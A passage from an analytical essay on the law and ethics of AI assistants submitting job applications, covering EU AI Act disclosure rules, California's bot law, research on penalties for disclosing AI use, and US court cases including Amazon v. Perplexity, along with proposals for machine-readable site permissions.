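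But the Commission expects an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or concludes contracts to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, the agent should disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Messages between machines are exempt only if they aren't intended to reach a person, and Ruth's application is intended to reach a recruiter.

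The answer probably depends on what Ruth does before the form goes out:

- **She reads the form and presses submit.** The rule probably doesn't apply, because the guidelines exempt AI output that a person has properly reviewed and sent.
- **She approves the form and the assistant presses submit.** This is less clear, since she has reviewed it but arguably hasn't sent it. Treating the two cases alike would be sensible.
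- **A service sends 200 applications that she hasn't read.** The exemption isn't available, and the Commission warns providers not to rely on the mere possibility of human review. The service would have to argue that submitting a form isn't interaction at all.
- **The assistant also answers the recruiter's emails.** The rule clearly applies.

Where the rule does apply, a Web Bot Auth signature isn't enough. The Commission considers machine-readable marks insufficient on their own because people can't see them, and it also rejects disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions. It gives an AI label at the top of an email as one example of a suitable notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

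A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. Clicks, web requests, single words and short strings of numbers don't need one. Ruth's invented salary would therefore not need a mark, but a cover letter the assistant composed generally would.

Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the extension has just ended. The extension came from an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The regulation didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

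Marking text as AI-generated may achieve little on a job form. A mark stored in a document's hidden data is lost when an assistant types the text into a plain box. A watermark in the choice of words might survive, but the recruiter would have to run a detector to find it.

### California's narrower rule

The California Legislature's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is older and covers much less. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

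The law almost certainly wouldn't cover Ruth's application. She isn't trying to deceive anyone, and applying for a job isn't normally a commercial sale. A freelancer whose bot bids for projects is closer to being covered, because a bid is an offer to sell services, but the law would still require intent to deceive. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). An account that Ruth uses herself and sometimes lets her assistant operate may not qualify as a bot.

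California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these limits. It would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when someone asked whether it was human, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

### The case for telling the recruiter

The law does not cover most applications, so the moral argument for disclosure matters more. The argument is that recruiters treat an application as a sign of effort and interest. Automation removes the effort and perhaps the interest, so an applicant who does not disclose it lets the recruiter believe something false.

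Recruiters infer effort from applications, or at least they used to. Anthropic's request to applicants depended on this inference, and the studies of Freelancer.com found that tailored letters once helped employers pick good workers. But this part of the argument gets weaker as more people use assistants, because a recruiter who assumes that software helped with every letter isn't misled when it did.

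An automated application can still show interest in a particular job. If Ruth picks the freight company from a list, reads the advertisement and lets the assistant do the typing, her application shows as much interest as one she typed herself. But if a service applies for her to every bookkeeping job within 20 miles, each application shows only that she wants a bookkeeping job.

The 311 Institute article describes a software engineer who let a bot apply for about 5,000 jobs and got around 20 interviews, an interview rate of 0.4%. He had previously got the same number from 200 to 300 applications by hand, a rate of 7% to 10%. This is one person's experience, and some of the gap must come from the bot's poor choice of jobs, but a recruiter would reasonably want to know whether a bot had submitted an application.

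An employer who isn't told that an AI assistant completed an application may or may not be misled, depending on what the application contains. A telephone number is equally useful whoever typed it. But if the cover letter claims that the applicant admires a company she has never heard of, disclosing the assistant's role wouldn't make the claim true. It would be better for her to read the letter and delete the sentence.

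The argument is therefore persuasive for applications that Ruth hasn't chosen or read, but it is a much weaker reason for her to disclose every use of software.

### Should applicants go first?

Many applicants will reply that employers use AI without telling them. The European Commission's guidelines mention a separate duty under the AI Act for organisations to tell people when they use high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them. Employment is among the high-risk uses, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). But Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* reports that the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems won't apply until December 2, 2027.

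If Article 50 covers job forms, an applicant's assistant may have to disclose itself 16 months before an employer has to disclose the software that ranks the applications. The gap is smaller for AI interviewers, because they interact directly with candidates and so already fall under the rule that took effect in August.

This is a good reason to make employers disclose sooner, but a weaker reason to mislead them, since the recruiter who wastes an afternoon on an interview usually didn't choose the company's software.

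### What honesty costs

Applicants also have reason to fear that disclosure will count against them. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants read about the work of people such as managers, professors and analysts, and rated how much they trusted them. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't mention it. The penalty persisted across different wordings, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it was smaller among participants who liked technology. Participants placed even less trust in people whose AI use was exposed by someone else.

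*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, is more directly relevant to hiring and reports four experiments with about 4,400 participants. Participants judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. In a simulated hiring task, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used AI preferred such candidates. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

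None of these experiments tested what happens when a recruiter learns that software submitted a real application, so the size of that penalty is unknown. Attitudes may also have softened as AI has spread. But even a modest penalty would discourage disclosure. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of an interview if nobody learns about her assistant, 8% if she discloses it and 4% if the recruiter finds out some other way. If e is the chance that the recruiter finds out, staying silent gives her

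10% × (1 − e) + 4% × e

which is better than 8% whenever e is below one third. At a 5% chance of discovery, silence would get her about 19 interviews from 200 applications, and honesty would get her 16.

Voluntary disclosure penalises honest applicants because they stand out for raising the subject. An employer can reduce this problem by asking every applicant whether they used an AI assistant. Some will lie, but making a false statement is riskier than leaving something out.

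A more serious objection is that a compulsory label stating that software submitted the application could hint at a disability, which employers in the United States generally can't ask about before making a job offer. Someone who can't use a keyboard, for example, may rely on an assistant for every form.

How much a label would reveal about disability depends on how many other people use assistants. Suppose 2 applicants in 100 use one because of a disability. If only 2 others use one, a labelled applicant has a 50% chance of being disabled. If 58 others do, the chance is about 3%. The risk of revealing a disability will fall as assistants spread, but asking applicants why they used software would bring it back.

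### A label or a statement

A recruiter also learns very little from a general label such as "AI was used in this application." A narrower statement would describe what Ruth did instead of which tools she used: "I chose this job, and I have read and approved every answer." The table shows when each statement would be true.

| How the application came about | "AI was used" | "I chose this job, and I have read and approved every answer" |
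|---|---|---|
| Ruth writes everything and an AI tool corrects her grammar | True | True |
| Ruth dictates her answers to an assistant and checks them | True | True |
| The assistant drafts the answers, and Ruth reads and corrects them | True | True |
| A service applies to 200 jobs and Ruth reads none of the forms | True | False |
| Ruth's sister chooses the job and fills in the form, and Ruth never reads it | False | False |

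A label disclosing AI use doesn't distinguish an applicant who dictates her answers from one who sends 200 unread forms, but a statement that the applicant has checked the application does. Anyone who has checked an application can make that statement without revealing a disability. Since it doesn't mention AI, it probably avoids most of the penalty for disclosing AI use. But it doesn't replace a truthful answer if the employer asks about AI, and it won't satisfy an employer that wants to see unaided writing.

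The statement is also easy to fake. A service could add it to every application, and Ruth could approve a form without reading it, as many participants in Yan's experiment seem to have done. The assistant should therefore add it only after showing her the completed form and getting her approval, not under a standing authorisation alone.

A maker could support the statement with a signature. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra headers, and Meunier and Major leave matters such as consent to separately signed fields. The assistant could sign a field stating that the user had approved this form, and include a digest of the contents. If Ruth later changed an answer without approving the form again, the digest would no longer match the contents. The maker would be vouching for the claim, and an employer that caught it lying could stop trusting its key. No standard for such a field exists yet,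 and the applicant tracking system would have to show the recruiter the result of the check.

If Ruth hasn't read the application, the assistant can't honestly use the statement. It would need a plainer notice, such as "An AI assistant sent this application for Ruth, who has not reviewed it." The recruiter would then know both facts the Commission expects an agent to disclose, that it is an AI and whom it acts for. Few applicants would want to send that notice, and they can avoid it by reading the application first.

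## Whether the site must agree as well as the user

Disclosing that software sent an application gives the employer a chance to object. Suppose the freight company states on its careers page, "We do not accept automated submissions." Ruth may still fill in the form by hand, but whether her assistant may do it for her depends partly on whether the assistant is a tool she is using or a separate visitor to the site.

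### "It is only my tool"

Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued over its shopping agent, describes the dispute as a fight for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Applied to Ruth, the argument behind that position runs:

1. The company lets Ruth submit its form.
2. Someone who may do a thing may use a tool to do it.
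3. The assistant is a tool that does what Ruth directs.
4. So the company lets Ruth submit its form with the assistant.

The company invites Ruth to apply, but an invitation can have conditions. If the company prohibits automated submissions on the page, anyone making this argument also has to show that the company isn't entitled to set that condition.

Permission to do something covers doing it with a pen or keyboard, but not with every tool. A lake owner who allows anglers can still ban nets, because the owner assumed that each person would catch only a few fish. A form that takes 15 minutes to complete similarly limits how many each person submits, and an assistant removes that limit.

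The assistant does only what Ruth directs if she dictates her answers and it types them. But if she gives it search criteria and it picks the employers and writes the letters, she never directed much of what the company receives.

### The assistant as a visitor

The opposing argument starts from the company's side:

1. The company owns its site and may decide who uses it.
2. The assistant is a visitor in its own right. Another firm built it, often runs it on its own machines, and designed it to make choices that Ruth doesn't make.
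3. Ruth's permission to visit doesn't entitle her to admit anyone else.
4. So the company may refuse the assistant, even if Ruth has approved the form.

A company has a say in who uses its site, but not complete freedom. Most American employers can't turn applicants away because of their religion, for example, and must make reasonable accommodations for applicants with disabilities.

Calling the assistant a visitor makes sense if it is a service that applies from its own servers while Ruth is asleep, but it is a strange description of a program on her laptop that copies her telephone number into a box. People also often send others on errands without asking the recipient first. If the company accepted paper applications, a friend could drop off Ruth's without asking the company's permission.

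### From a screen reader to 500 applications

A *screen reader* reads a page aloud so that a blind person can use it. It doesn't choose what to send, and few people would say a site may refuse it. The visitor argument can explain this, since a screen reader isn't much like a visitor. But that reasoning gives less protection to someone who can't use a keyboard and relies on an AI assistant, because the assistant does make choices. If the freight company bans assistants, it should make an exception for that applicant or offer another way to apply.

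Password managers fill in usernames and passwords that the user has saved, and many store an encrypted copy on the maker's servers. So a tool doesn't become a separate visitor to the site just because it uses another company's computers.

A paid human helper is a problem for both arguments. Suppose Ruth pays a careers adviser $40 to sit beside her and complete the form. The adviser is not a tool, yet hardly anyone would think the freight company has to approve the adviser as well as Ruth. The company would have reason to object only if it had asked for her unaided work.

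If Ruth's assistant fills in one form and she reads it before it is sent, the company receives roughly what the adviser would have helped her send. She chose the position, and the recruiter has one application to read from someone who wants the job.

Now suppose a service sends 500 applications to 500 employers overnight, and Ruth reads none of them. The freight company still receives only one, so it can't tell from the number that anything is different. But nobody chose the company or checked the answers, and the harm from the volume is spread across all 500 employers and the other applicants. A job board that carries many of those vacancies can see the total, so it is better placed than any single employer to set a limit.

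These cases are easier to sort by asking whether the employer receives something its invitation to apply didn't cover. If the site has no rule on automation, an assistant can reasonably submit a form Ruth has read. If nobody will read the forms before they are sent, the service should get the site's permission even when there is no rule. If the site has clearly refused automation, the assistant should stop even when Ruth has read the form, and give her the answers to enter herself. This takes her a few minutes, and she or the assistant's maker can still argue openly that the rule is unreasonable.

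### What the terms forbid

The large job sites have rules on automated use. LinkedIn's user agreement has for years prohibited bots and other unauthorised automated use of the site, and LinkedIn can restrict or close the accounts of members who break it. Indeed's terms have prohibited automating its application process except with Indeed's own tools. The rules on employers' own careers pages vary more. Many of these pages let people apply without opening an account, so an applicant may never have agreed to any terms.

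A ban on "automated methods", read literally, could cover password managers, which site operators rarely mind. Such a broad clause is therefore weak evidence of what an operator objects to. If the clause mentions automated applications, there is little doubt that the operator objects to them.

The penalty for breaking the terms usually falls on the user. If LinkedIn closes Ruth's account, she loses her contacts and her messages from recruiters in the middle of a job search, while the auto-apply service loses one customer. Suppose the service saves her 20 hours of typing, which she values at $20 an hour, but carries a 10% chance of losing her an account worth $5,000 to her. Her expected loss is $500, against a saving of $400. The service should tell her about the site's rule before she signs up, because she can't make this comparison without knowing the rule.

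Some sites also ask visitors to prove that they are human. An assistant should treat such a check as a sign that the site doesn't want automation at that point, and hand the page to Ruth. The sign is weaker than a written rule, since some sites show the check to everyone to keep out spam. But if Ruth passes the check and the assistant then sends another 50 applications by itself, the site has been misled about who is using it.

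### Three cases before AI agents

The main American law on accessing other people's computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. A company can also sue under the Act if a violation costs the company at least $5,000 in a year.

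*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company, Power, whose site showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, Power also caused promotional messages to go to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop, but Power carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that Power could at first have taken the users' consent as permission, but not after the letter. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in despite the friend's consent.

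The decision is the best legal support for the visitor argument, though an assistant that submits one completed form is much less alarming than the visitor in that case. The court also held that breaking a site's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the Act.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put something off limits.

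In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had been collecting information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit decided that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in. But later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment to end the case.

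A careers page open to everyone looks more like the public profiles in hiQ than the Facebook accounts in Power, so the freight company would probably struggle to show that Ruth's assistant had hacked it. A breach-of-contract claim is a more realistic risk, mainly on sites where she has an account.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity didn't have permission to send AI agents to Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for breaching its terms by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone.

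On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*. A central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the site's terms controlled, and Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she sided with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal.

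The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on August 4. Judge Smith (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, which rests mainly on how the software works. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, a point Smith took partly from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others.

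From there the reasoning was:

1. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't put Perplexity inside Amazon's servers.
3. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

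Smith added that courts should read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity access its site.

The ruling is close to the tool argument, but it settles much less than Ruth might hope because it covers only the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court. Smith left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry, and whether other kinds of claim could succeed. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

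The reasoning also depends on which computer contacts the site. An assistant in Ruth's own browser works much like Comet, but an auto-apply service that submits forms from its own servers communicates directly with the employer's site. That service would have a harder time arguing that only Ruth had accessed it, even though she may see no difference between the two products.

If the assistant is only the user's tool, then it is the user who breaks the site's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman worries that after the ruling, sites will add more barriers to their terms, and people will run into legal trouble unless they check their permission to visit every service they use. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a wish that Amazon had expressed so clearly. He mentions a 2007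 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. Makers of assistants could therefore still be liable on other grounds.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

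On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity acted unlawfully.

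### Amazon blocks Muse

A site that can recognise an assistant can block it without a court order. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, on September 20, 2026, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it. Meta had declined the request, according to Constantin. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

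Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Meta could address the complaints about identity and passwords, which concern honesty and security. But it could fully answer the complaint about personalisation only by having Muse show people Amazon's own pages, because that complaint is partly about who controls what the customer sees.

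An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that offers users a choice of shops. It suits Ruth's application less well, because the freight company advertised the vacancy to her and she chose to reply. It might suit an auto-apply service, which tells customers it can get them into thousands of employers' systems.

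The case against letting large sites choose which assistants to admit is mostly about competition. Perplexity said Amazon was suing because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it was deciding whether to admit its competitors. If every large site did the same, people would have to pick an assistant based on which sites allowed it. A new company might have a better assistant but, unlike a company the size of Meta, be too small to get Amazon to negotiate.

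LinkedIn similarly sells its own application assistant and restricts other people's. It could defend the difference by pointing out that members who use its tool press submit themselves, but that would not justify excluding an outside tool that also leaves submission to the member.

The competition argument is a good reason to make large sites apply the same conditions to every assistant, including their own. For example, a site could require assistants to identify themselves, stay within a limit and get the user's approval. The argument doesn't justify denying sites any say, and it is weak against the freight company, which doesn't sell an assistant and can't keep anyone out of the job market.

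### Permission that software can read

An assistant often has to infer what a site allows from legal terms, a human-verification check or a sudden block. A site could instead publish a list of what assistants may do there. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes a format that would suit such a list. It argues that web agents should use *typed actions*, which it calls "web verbs", instead of individual clicks. A web verb is a named function with defined inputs, a structured result and documented behaviour. In one example, an agent gives two places to a function called get_direction and receives the distance, travel time and route.

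The paper is mainly about reliability. In one comparison, a user asked for hotels ranked by their total distance to several museums. An agent that worked by clicking measured a single route through all the museums and used its length as the total. With web verbs, the agent wrote a short program that added up the separate distances. Jiang and colleagues built verbs for more than ten websites and report success on all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tried. They chose the tasks and built the verbs themselves, so the result shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar employer's site.

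Web verbs can also have preconditions, which must be true before the action runs, and a permission manifest, which lists what the action may do. The table shows how the freight company might declare a submitApplication function.

| Part | What the company might declare | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any assistant that signs its requests | The assistant knows it is welcome, and the company knows who runs it |
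| Inputs | Work permit: yes or no, from the applicant only. Expected salary: optional | The assistant can leave the salary blank instead of inventing one |
| Preconditions | The vacancy is open, and this person hasn't applied for it | A duplicate fails before it reaches a recruiter |
| Effects | Creates a record that a recruiter will read. Adds the applicant to the mailing list only if "marketing" is set to yes | Nobody joins the list through a pre-ticked box |
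| Reversal | The applicant can edit answers until the closing date. After that, only the company can withdraw the application | The assistant can judge how costly a mistake would be |
| Limits | Three applications per person each year | Software can enforce the limit without a model's judgement |
| Approval | The applicant must approve the completed answers and the certification | A general instruction to apply for jobs isn't enough |
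| Result | A receipt number and a copy of the stored record | After a timeout, the assistant can check before trying again |

The company couldn't verify every part of this. It would have to take the assistant maker's word that Ruth had approved the answers, unless the maker signed a statement saying so. Ruth's assistant shouldn't fully trust the company either. A fake employer could declare that a passport scan is required and that no approval is necessary. A site's declaration should therefore be able to add safeguards but never remove the ones Ruth or the maker has set.

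How much a single function does also matters. Jiang and colleagues warn that a shopping function that combines search, cart and checkout would hide choices the agent needs to make. The freight company could offer one function that checks a draft and another that submits it, so the assistant could show Ruth the result before submitting.

A web verb can exist without the site's permission. Jiang and colleagues want outside developers to be able to build verbs for sites that haven't published any, by packaging the clicks a person would make. That could help the idea spread, but an outsider's submitApplication function for the freight company's site isn't evidence that the company agrees to assistants using it. Assistants would need to treat such a function like ordinary clicking, and a directory of verbs should mark which ones come from the site.

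WebMCP, a proposed browser standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft have worked on, lets a page offer functions to an assistant in the user's browser. Because the page supplies these functions, they are better evidence that the site agrees. In an early version, a site could also label an ordinary form as a function. The browser would then let the assistant fill in the fields but leave the user to press the submit button, unless the site allowed automatic submission. That is a sensible default for job forms, but even when a site allows automatic submission, the assistant can't infer from this that Ruth has approved the answers.

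Official interfaces for sending applications already exist, but they mostly serve employers and their business partners. Greenhouse, for example, lets any program read the questions for a published vacancy, but a program needs a key from the employer to submit an application. An employer could issue keys to the makers of assistants, limit the number of applications from each applicant, and cancel the key of any maker that ignored the limit. But large makers could collect thousands of keys more easily than small ones, so a public declaration that any assistant can follow would be better for competition.

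Some employers will still want to refuse assistants, and they can use a declaration to do that too. If the freight company published "no automated submissions" in a machine-readable format, Ruth's assistant could tell her before starting the application and prepare answers for her to enter by hand.
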